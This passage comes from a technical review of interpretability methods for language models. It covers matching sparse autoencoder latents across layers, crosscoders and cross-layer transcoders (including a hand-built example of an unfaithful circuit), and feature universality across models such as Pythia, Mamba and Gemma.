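$$I(s,u,t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}$$

Each expectation is the target's average activation over all tokens, or over the tokens on which the named latents are active. Suppose the average is 1 overall, 2 when the state latent is active and 3 when the update latent is active. If the two effects add, the average with both active is 4 and the score is zero. If that average is instead 8 and the standard deviation is 2, the score is (8 − 2 − 3 + 1) / 2 = 2.

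A high score is still only a correlation, so Droste and colleagues removed the update latent on tokens where both it and the state latent were active:

$$A_z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t \mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}$$

where $\tilde z_t$ is the target's activation after the removal. They count an effect as strong if $A_z$ is at least 2 in either direction.

| Triples in Pythia-160M | Number tested | Strong effects | Share |
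|---|---|---|---|
| All | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% |
| Update-target cosine at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% |
| Update-target cosine at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |

A high cosine between update and target is therefore a good sign of a causal link, but most links don't have one. Only 5.9% of the strong triples have an update-target cosine of 0.7 or more. Both cosines are below 0.7 in 88.0% of the strong triples, and even with the threshold lowered to 0.4, both are below it in 62.1%.

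The result was weaker for layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples there, and 12,139 had strong effects. Lowering the threshold helped more here and cut the share that both cosines miss from 53.6% to 18.9%. When they chose 30,000 triples by update-target cosine instead, the selection included 68.2% of the strong ones, compared with 13.8% when they chose by state-target cosine. Because they tested only part of the Gemma atlas, the results don't show how many strong effects cosine would miss overall.

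The term "strong" can also be misleading. Most latents are inactive on most tokens, so their standard deviation over all tokens is small. A latent with value 5 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If Droste and colleagues calculated the standard deviation over all tokens, as their formula suggests, a drop from 5 to 4 would count as strong, even though the latent would still be clearly active.

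Low cosines are also less surprising once we consider activation size. The removal happens after the MLP has run, and the result goes straight into the target's SAE, so the change in the target's raw output is again the update latent's activation multiplied by $e_t \cdot d_u$. If the activation is 10 and the product is 0.3, the raw output falls by 3. The cosine would be the same if the activation were 0.1, because it doesn't depend on how active the update latent is.

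The main test covers only the link from update to target. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed state latents and measured the update latents. In 3,765 of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, the update latent fell by at least two standard deviations. This suggests that many state latents act through the MLP, but it doesn't test whether the full triple works as a combination. That would require comparing the target after removing the state latent, the update latent, both and neither. The triples also aren't independent, because an update latent with a strong effect on a target can appear in many triples with different state latents.

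Testing every combination would take too long. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed 4,065 latents one at a time from a network trained on data from individual cells, which took 17.7 hours on one Apple M2 Max GPU. At the same speed, removing every pair would take about four years. Droste and colleagues therefore have to filter, but the atlas can miss causes they filter out.

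### A cause is not an earlier copy

One feature can cause a different feature to activate. Suppose one latent responds to the word "York", and an MLP block combines it with information about the previous word to activate a latent for New York. Removing the "York" latent may switch off the New York latent, but they are different features, since only the first responds to "Duke of York". A low cosine similarity between them correctly indicates this, but doesn't show that one helps activate the other.

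This limits what we can conclude about matching from the 88.0%. The atlas is designed to find latents that the MLP changes. If the residual stream carries a feature through the layer and the MLP doesn't change it, the measured change is zero and the feature drops out of the ranking. The atlas therefore can't show how many persistent features cosine would miss. To measure that, researchers would have to find pairs of latents that represent the same feature at both layers by some other standard, such as responding to the same inputs, and count how many pairs have a low cosine.

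Droste and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for the parts of a flow graph that describe computation. A block can create a feature through a latent that points only slightly in the target's direction, and the feature then appears unexplained in the graph. This may be one reason "From nowhere" was the largest group. A high residual score is still reasonable evidence that a feature persists, but low attention and MLP scores are poor evidence that neither block contributed to it.

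Interventions can also miss real causes. Balcells and colleagues removed GPT-2 latents one at a time and found that the average effect on a latent in the next layer increased only weakly with each of their four similarity measures. They point out that two earlier latents may each be enough to activate the later one, in which case removing either has no effect because the other still activates it. Two latents can therefore be related even if removing one doesn't change the other, and a large effect doesn't prove that they are the same.

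A causal test of identity should compare what the two latents do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes such a test for SAEs trained on the same layer of an image encoder with different seeds. It removes a latent's contribution $a_i$ from the activations h and measures the change in the encoder's output:

$$\delta_i = g(h - a_i) - g(h)$$

where g is the rest of the network. It then does the same with the latent's match in the second SAE and compares the two changes. If a feature is split across several latents in the second SAE, the method can also use a combination of them.

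The same idea could work across layers, for example by removing a latent at layer 10 in one run and its match at layer 11 in another. But removing the earlier latent also changes what layer 11's blocks receive, so even two copies of the same feature could have somewhat different effects.

### Training SAEs to make the links clearer

All these methods look for links between SAEs that were trained separately. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead train each layer's latents to predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. They first train the last layer's latents to reproduce the model's output, then work backwards. Each layer keeps its own dictionary.

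They measure the links by multiplying the next layer's encoder vectors by the current layer's decoder directions, which accounts for the difference between reading and writing. For each latent, they calculate the share of its total absolute coupling that goes to its five strongest targets. In GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 54.5% with their method and 23.1% with ordinary SAEs. The links were much less concentrated when training continued on the next layer's full activation vector instead of the sparse target.

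In one chain, a latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. In other chains, a latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, several attribution latents merged, and a latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor. Kaneko and colleagues caution that their measures of correspondence overlap with the method's training objective, so some of the clearer links may come from that objective rather than from the language model. They have not yet traced any feature's causal path through every layer.

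## Training one dictionary over all the layers of a model

Kaneko and colleagues train neighbouring layers' dictionaries to fit together, but each layer still has its own list of latents. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders, which have one list for all the layers, in October 2024 in a research note they described as preliminary. Each latent in a crosscoder has a single activation value per token, which applies at every layer, and a separate decoder direction for each layer. Latent 4,012 is the same latent at layer 3 and layer 20 by construction, so latents don't need to be matched across layers afterwards. Whether one latent also corresponds to one feature depends on the training objective.

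### The crosscoder's equations

The encoder adds up contributions from all the layers, and each layer has its own decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell\, h_\ell + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = b_d^\ell + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer ℓ and $d_i^\ell$ is the decoder direction of latent i at that layer. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert$$

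Unlike an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder leaves the lengths of its decoder vectors free, because a latent's decoder length at each layer shows how much it contributes there. If that length is near zero at layer 3, the latent contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of layer 3. The sparsity penalty includes these lengths, so training can't lower it just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

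### How the penalty decides what to merge

The penalty above uses the sum of a latent's decoder lengths. The obvious alternative joins all its decoder directions into one long vector and takes the length of that:

$$\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a concept is present at two layers, with a decoder length of 1 at each and an activation value of 1. The crosscoder can represent it as one latent that writes to both layers, or as two latents, one for each layer.

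| Penalty | One latent | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of lengths | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Root of summed squares | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The sum of lengths gives the same penalty whether one latent represents a concept at every layer or a separate latent represents it at each layer. The root gives a smaller penalty for the single latent, and the gap grows with the number of layers. For a concept present at 18 layers, the root penalty is 4.24 with one latent and 18 with 18 latents.

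The root can also merge different features into one latent. Suppose feature A is active at layer 1 on 100 tokens, and feature B is active at layer 5 on 99 of the same tokens, all with strength 1. With λ = 0.1, separate latents give a loss of 0.1 × (100 + 99) = 19.9. A single latent for both gives a penalty of 0.1 × 100 × 1.41 = 14.1, plus a squared error of 1 on the token where B is absent, for a total of 15.1. The loss is therefore lower with one latent. Under the sum of lengths, a single latent gives 20 + 1 = 21 and separate latents still give 19.9, so whether A and B count as one feature depends on the choice of loss.

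Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of lengths in all their experiments. The sum makes the loss comparable to that of separate SAEs, because a crosscoder whose latents each write to only one layer has the same penalty as a set of SAEs. It is also better for finding latents specific to particular layers. They found that the root gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents over the whole model, and they consider it preferable when the sum's two advantages don't matter.

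Even with the neutral penalty, merging two latents helps because the merged latent takes up one dictionary entry instead of two, leaving the other free to represent something else. How much a crosscoder merges may therefore depend on how scarce its entries are.

### Why merge layers at all?

One reason to train a single dictionary over all the layers is that a model may compute a feature in several layers at once. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the MLP blocks of neighboring layers, such as layers 5 and 6, receive almost the same vector. If a computation needs only one step, the model can divide it between the two blocks, which then act almost like two halves of one larger block. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on either block's output alone would capture only part of the feature.

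The other reason is that separate SAEs put copies of the same feature in a circuit diagram. Their hypothetical example needs 13 latents with separate SAEs and three with an ideal crosscoder. Merging the copies also makes circuits quicker to trace. Suppose latent i reads from layer 10, and its activity depends on something that latent j, which reads from layer 1, wrote to layer 10. A researcher can go straight from i to j without following copies through layers 2 to 9.

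The design above has a drawback for that kind of tracing. Its encoder reads every layer, so information from layer 18 can help rebuild layer 1, even though information in the network flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore distinguish three variants.

| Variant | Each latent reads from | Each latent helps to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
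| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | the residual stream before one layer's MLP block | the outputs of that MLP block and all later ones |

Strictly causal crosscoders are also called cross-layer transcoders. By themselves they can't represent what the attention blocks compute.

### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They first rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer contributed comparably to the loss. A crosscoder with F latents needs an encoder and a decoder vector for every latent at every layer, so training it takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with F latents each, which together have 18 times as many latents.

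For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the per-layer SAEs. This means the layers have a lot in common that shared latents can represent. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss at large budgets. At the same reconstruction error, far fewer latents were active per token across the whole model in the crosscoder than in the SAEs. Much of this difference comes from duplicate latents in the SAEs, since a feature that persists for ten layers adds one active latent to the crosscoder's count and up to ten to the SAEs'.

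Researchers could in principle get the same saving by grouping SAE latents after training by when they are active. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random, as the low match rates between retrained SAEs confirm.

In a random sample of 50 latents, most had a decoder length that peaked at one layer. The length sometimes dropped suddenly on either side of the peak, but more often it faded gradually, and many latents kept a substantial length at most or all of the layers. A gradual rise could mean that several layers compute the feature together, or that one layer computes it and the next amplifies it. Decoder lengths can't rule out the second explanation.

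Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders in which each latent covers only a window of K neighbouring layers. If most features spanned only a few layers, short windows would capture most of the benefit with less compute. Instead, the loss changed roughly linearly between K = 1, which is equivalent to separate SAEs, and K = 18, so the benefit did not level off at any window length. The weakly causal variant used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one but needed three to four times as many latents for the same performance.

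### Drift

Lindsey and colleagues compared the decoder directions of individual latents across layers. The directions were much more stable than chance, but most changed substantially, even between layers where the latent had a large decoder length. If the residual stream only carried a feature forward, its decoder direction would be the same at every layer. The latents varied widely. One kept a fairly stable direction for as long as it lasted, another changed direction about as fast as it faded, and a third persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

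Lindsey and colleagues studied how this happens in a single MLP block by training a crosscoder that reads only the residual stream before the block but reconstructs both that stream and the block's output. They then measured how each latent's decoder norm was split between the two. The latents fell into three clear groups: some were present only in the stream before the block, some in both, and some only in the block's output. The block seems to have newly computed the last group.

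Because every latent reads from the stream before the block, the inputs to a new latent are easy to find from its encoder vector and the earlier latents' decoder directions and activation values. Lindsey and colleagues report anecdotally that the new latents often stood for something more abstract than their inputs. For example, one responds to words for uniqueness such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs each respond to one of these words in specific contexts.

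For latents with between 30% and 70% of their decoder length in the output, they compared the decoder directions on the two sides. The similarity was positive on average but fairly low, and varied a lot. They conclude that MLP blocks may preserve the meaning of many features but write them along a different axis. If a feature has length 1 in the residual stream and each block adds 0.5 in a new perpendicular direction, its cosine similarity with the original direction is 0.89 after one block and 0.71 after four.

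A latent's decoder direction can also drift because later layers compute something new, even if the original feature's direction stays the same. Training fits the crosscoder's decoder direction at each layer to predict that layer's activation as well as possible, so the direction includes anything that regularly accompanies the latent. For example, if a latent for the word "Merry" is active at layer 2, and later layers usually add a prediction of "Christmas", the latent's direction at those layers will include part of that prediction.

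### One direction for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single ordinary SAE on activations from all layers. They treated the activations from different layers as separate training examples, so each latent has the same direction at every layer but can have a different activation value at each. Like Yun and colleagues' 2021 dictionary, this SAE identifies features by direction.

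Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on a single prompt, most were active at only one. To measure the difference, they treated each latent's activation values as a distribution over layers and computed that distribution's variance. For example, a latent that is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 6 on the other half has a variance of 0 on each token but 4 over all tokens together.

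In their main models, the variance in the layer at which a typical latent was active, taken over all tokens, was 54% to 88% of the total variance over all latents and tokens. On a single token, it was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's variance over all tokens. The same latent therefore tends to be active at different layers on different tokens, and usually at only a few layers on any one token.

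Drift could explain both this result and the crosscoder's long-lasting latents, even though the two look like opposites. When a feature's direction changes across layers, a latent with a fixed direction soon stops matching it and another latent replaces it, while a crosscoder latent can follow the change. A latent can also switch off without drift. Lawson and colleagues allowed only 32 active latents per token and layer, so a latent can drop out because 32 others have become stronger than it.

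They tested whether a change of coordinates between layers explained the result. The tuned lens is a set of learned maps, one per layer, that translate activations into the space of the final layer. Applying it before the SAE somewhat increased the spread on single tokens and reduced the spread over all tokens to about 37% to 41% of the total, but the overall pattern did not change. If all features rotated together, a good map for each layer should have undone the rotation. Either the features rotate in different ways, as they do in the crosscoder, or the tuned lens is the wrong map for this because it is designed to predict the next token.

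Each design also determines part of the result in advance. A crosscoder latent has one activation value for all layers, so it can't be active at layer 3 but not layer 8 for one token, then active at layer 8 but not layer 3 for another. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design and dropped it, partly because it couldn't show how a latent's activation changes with depth. They also doubted that the same set of latents should describe a token at every layer, since early layers mostly represent the token itself and later layers represent more of its context.

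### How many layers does a latent depend on?

Decoder lengths show where a latent writes, but not which layers determine its activation value. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured this by setting one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero and recording the average relative change $S_i^\ell$ in the latent's activation. They call the following ratio functional coherence:

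$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

Functional coherence is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer, and equals the number of layers if it depends on all of them equally. Norm coherence is the same ratio with decoder lengths in place of $S_i^\ell$. For a crosscoder on eight layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. So the latents wrote to nearly all the layers but mostly depended on one or two.

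Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. That seems too strong for features that persist across layers. If the same information is present at eight layers, reading it from one is enough to reconstruct it at the other seven, and weakly causal crosscoders are designed to do this. But when functional coherence is low, a wide spread of decoder lengths is poor evidence that several layers compute the feature together.

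One proposal changes crosscoder training in two ways. First, each layer's encoder and decoder vectors combine a limited set of shared components instead of being independent. Second, training hides each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5% but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct it, so a latent that reads only one layer fails when that layer is hidden. On Pythia-410M, the two changes together doubled functional coherence, but the shared components alone did not have this effect. Hiding layers directly rewards latents for reading several of them, so the higher score partly measures what the training rewarded.

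The shared components improved the latents in other ways. The table shows how well individual latents identified the right category in six text-classification tasks (average F1 score, in per cent).

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared components | Shared components and hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
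| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The version without hiding scores best, so depending on more layers isn't what makes a latent useful for classification. It may matter more for whether a latent represents a concept or a surface pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini classified 405 of the standard crosscoder's latents as concepts and 6,624 as surface patterns. With both changes, the numbers were 3,319 and 4,153. Demou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o mini isn't always reliable on this distinction, and each result comes from a single training run.

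### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds the same activations that it reads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits through MLP blocks. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends this to later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs for attribution graphs of an 18-layer model and of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ is

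$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{k \to \ell} f^k$$

where $f^k$ holds the activation values of the latents that read from layer k, and $W_d^{k \to \ell}$ holds their decoder directions for layer ℓ. The sparsity penalty uses the length of each latent's joined decoder vector, so it is a version of the root that rewards merging.

The graphs were simpler as a result. With 10 million latents, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders trained separately on each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced this chain with latents at layer 1. Such chains may be necessary in the model itself, because the residual stream of many models grows with depth and each layer rescales it before reading it. Old information therefore becomes harder to read unless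 the model keeps amplifying it.

Merging can hide interactions between latents. In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't contain this interaction. If it also happens in the model itself, the CLT gives a wrong account of the mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

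When the largest CLT replaced the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because it used only prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Another test removed latents one at a time and compared the actual effects with the influence that the graph assigned to each connection. The rank correlation was 0.72. Part of this agreement is automatic, because direct connections are nearly certain to hold when the attention patterns are frozen. The test is more informative about whether indirect effects also follow the graph.

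For a broader test, they perturbed the original model and its CLT-based replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction of the changes about as well. Both versions keep the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, and Barez and colleagues point out that the replacement misrepresents the model when an intervention would have changed those factors substantially.

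### When merging skips a step

A CLT can predict every activation correctly and still get the computation wrong. Lange and colleagues demonstrate this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer compute

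$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a differs from b, one of the first two neurons has value 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It predicted both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. Four of them activated for the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and the other four activated for a pair that doesn't differ. In the real network, the second layer computes the answer from the first layer's results, and removing the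 second layer's neuron destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders learned both steps correctly.

This happens because of the penalty described at the beginning of this section. Once a first-layer latent is active, adding a decoder of equal length for the second layer raises its penalty from 1 to 1.41, while activating a separate second-layer latent would add another 1. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the sum of the decoder lengths instead. A reader who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3, an open-weight model, reported little change in how active latents were distributed across the layers.

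The form of the penalty may explain why. Ameisen and colleagues apply tanh to each latent's decoder length times its activation, and tanh levels off at 1. Two latents with scaled values of 3 each have a total penalty of 0.995 + 0.995 = 1.99, while one latent with the summed value of 6 has a penalty of 1.00. Merging two strongly active latents therefore still roughly halves the penalty, however the lengths are combined.

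Evidence from language models fits this account but is less direct. In a CLT that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from layers 0 and 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B and found that most latents had more than 80% of their decoder length in layers after the one they read. A group of late-layer latents that resembled single neurons had only about 50%. A high share is unsurprising for an early latent, because dividing the length equally over 16 layers would also put most of it in later ones.

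The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about a model. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, one group of latents promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists. Together they make "sell" nearly certain, which suggests that general grammar helps produce the memorised text. In the CLT graph, the path runs almost directly from the words of the licence to the output, which suggests pure memorisation.

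The present-tense latents were also active outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". This supports the per-layer account but doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows the model's real circuit, per-layer transcoders can also show steps that the model doesn't perform, and different groups trained the two tools in different ways.

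We can't tell which of these accounts is right by comparing outputs, because the CLT for the hand-built network matched that network's outputs perfectly. The same caution applies to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), which used CLTs to replace parts of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Replacing the last layers' representations of image patches changed only 2.5% of classifications. This shows that the CLT preserves what those layers contribute to the result, but not that it computes that contribution in the same way.

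Lange and colleagues propose a test to distinguish a feature computed jointly by several layers from a chain of steps. The researcher blocks the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote, while leaving both layers' other inputs intact. The behaviour should survive if the layers contribute to the same feature in parallel, and fail if the later layer needs the earlier one's result. The test is easy to run in the hand-built network, because every intermediate value has its own direction. In a language model, the researcher would first have to know which direction carries the intermediate result, and a CLT that has skipped the step has no latent for it.

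## Matching features between separately trained models

Two separately trained models don't share a residual stream, so researchers usually match latents between them by correlating their activations on the same text. They pair each latent with its most strongly correlated latent in the other model, drop the pairs that fail a set of filters, and compare the rest with randomly shuffled pairs.

### Lining up the text

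Pairing activation values token by token fails when the models have different tokenizers. Suppose model A splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", while model B splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able". Model A has two values for the word and model B has three, so the positions of all later tokens no longer match.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) aligns the text with a method that Jiralerspong and Bricken had developed for two models. The algorithm starts a window in each model's token sequence and keeps extending the window with the shortest text until all the windows contain the same text. For example, suppose the windows start as "un" for model A and "unbel" for model B. Model A's window is shorter, so it grows to "unbelievable". Model B's window then grows to "unbeliev" and finally to "unbelievable". The method records each model's activation only at the last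 token of the window, so the data do not include a latent that is active only on "un".

### Two copies of a one-layer transformer

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Each transformer had its own SAE. For each of the 4,096 latents in the first SAE, they looked for the most correlated latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72. The same search among the transformers' neurons gave a median of 0.46. Each latent had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron, which may account for some of the difference.

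They also checked whether matched latents have the same effect on the output. In a one-layer model, a latent's logit weights approximate how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. These weights often differed even when the activations matched. Two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. Both latents in another pair respond to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations and predict the full stop after it. Their activation correlation was 0.98, but their logit-weight correlation was negative.

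The full stop was the only token with a large weight in both models. The other weights were small and looked like interference, but they were so numerous that they determined the correlation. Bricken and colleagues therefore tried a measure that counts only the effects that matter on real text. On each token, they multiplied the latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Latents with similar activations usually had similar scores on this measure, which supports activation correlation as a measure of similarity in one-layer models. In a deeper model, a latent also acts through later layers, which logit weights don't capture.

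Bricken and colleagues call agreement between two such similar models the "most minimal version of universality". They had some evidence for a stronger version, because other researchers had reported similar features in other models, including features for French and for prime factors. These comparisons matched features by theme and did not use correlations.

### A transformer and a Mamba model

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared features in two models with different architectures, Pythia-160M and a Mamba model. They also made two comparisons that show how much disagreement to expect when the architecture is the same.

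| What each Pythia latent is compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.74 |

The average for Mamba is 0.26 below a perfect correlation. Retraining the SAEs accounts for 0.19 of this, retraining the language model for another 0.05, and changing the architecture for only 0.02. The 0.02 may be too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each latent had twice as many candidate matches.

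The differences for individual latents were also mostly small. A latent's score against Mamba minus its score against the reseeded Pythia model was near zero for more than 60% of latents and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, the correlations were slightly lower but the pattern was similar.

More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba latent, but most of these are single-token latents, which the correlation measure is biased towards. Latents whose best correlation was below about 0.2 usually had no recognisable pattern when GPT-4o rated their activations. Some of the latents without a match may therefore be SAE errors that don't represent any feature in Pythia.

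The search covered every layer of Mamba, but a latent at layer ℓ of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one near layer 2ℓ of Mamba's 24. This agreement in relative depth is further evidence that the matches aren't accidental. The two models seem to build up their features in a similar order.

Both models were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer. The results therefore show that the architecture makes little difference when the data are the same, but not that models trained on different data would agree as closely. Wang and colleagues also compared the two models' neurons and found almost no similarity, so picking the best match from many candidates isn't enough to produce high scores for neurons. But the neuron comparison doesn't show how many latents would match without any training.

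Token-by-token correlation can also miss a match if two models represent the same thing at different positions. If one latent is active on a name and its counterpart is active on the token after the name, their correlation is close to zero. Wang and colleagues found a similar delay in Mamba when they studied induction, in which a model that has read "A B" predicts B after the next A. Transformers and Mamba do this in a similar way, but Mamba writes the information about B into its internal memory one token later. It is unclear whether this affects the latents, since the SAEs read the residual stream and not that memory.

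### Do the latents have the same arrangement?

Lan and colleagues accept that SAEs for different models may learn different latents, but propose that the latents' decoder directions are still arranged similarly, which they call analogous feature universality. For example, two models might have completely different directions for "cat", "dog" and "France", but in both models "cat" could be close to "dog" and far from "France". If the hypothesis holds, techniques such as steering might transfer from one model to another through a suitable transformation.

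To test this, they write the decoder directions of the paired latents as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, so that row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same pair. They then use two measures to compare the matrices.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. It computes the distance between every two rows within each matrix,

$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

and then the rank correlation between the distances in X and those in Y. Suppose the distances for cat–dog, cat–France and dog–France are 0.5, 1.3 and 1.4 in model A and 0.7, 1.2 and 1.3 in model B. The order is the same, so RSA is 1. If we wrongly pair "cat" in model A with "France" in model B and vice versa, model B's distances become 1.3, 1.2 and 0.7, and RSA is −1. The result therefore depends on correct pairing.

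Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares axes. It first reduces each matrix to the few axes along which its rows vary most, which gives $U_X$ and $U_Y$. It then looks for the combination of axes in each space that makes the paired latents line up best:

$$\max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(U_X a,\ U_Y b)$$

The search can continue with further combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the SVCCA score is the average of the correlations. Rotating a model's coordinates changes neither the SVCCA score nor the distances in RSA. SVCCA is more lenient than RSA because it also allows some axes to be stretched more than others, which would change the distances in RSA.

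Lan and colleagues applied both measures to several pairs of models.

| Models and layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11, and Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.30 | – |

For the first pair of models, random pairing gave an SVCCA of 0.009 and an RSA of 0.0004. Scores were usually highest between middle layers. Layer 0 was never significantly similar to any layer of the other model.

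They also tested groups of latents with related meanings. GPT-4 produced lists of words for each group, and a latent belonged to the group if its five most activating tokens included one of those words. The table compares layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The numbers in brackets are averages for shuffled pairs.

| Group | Pythia: latents | Pythia: SVCCA | Gemma: latents | Gemma: SVCCA |
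|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

All the scores are significantly higher than those for shuffled pairs except Countries in Gemma, where p = 0.07.

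### How the filters affect the scores

The filters removed most of the latents. Between layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B and layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, 3,553 of 16,384 latents remained, or 22%. For the Pythia layers in the table, 4,796 of 32,768 remained, or 15%. A pair is kept only if its latents share a top token, so the filter selects latents that already match on a particular word. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because the shuffled pairs come from the same selected latents.

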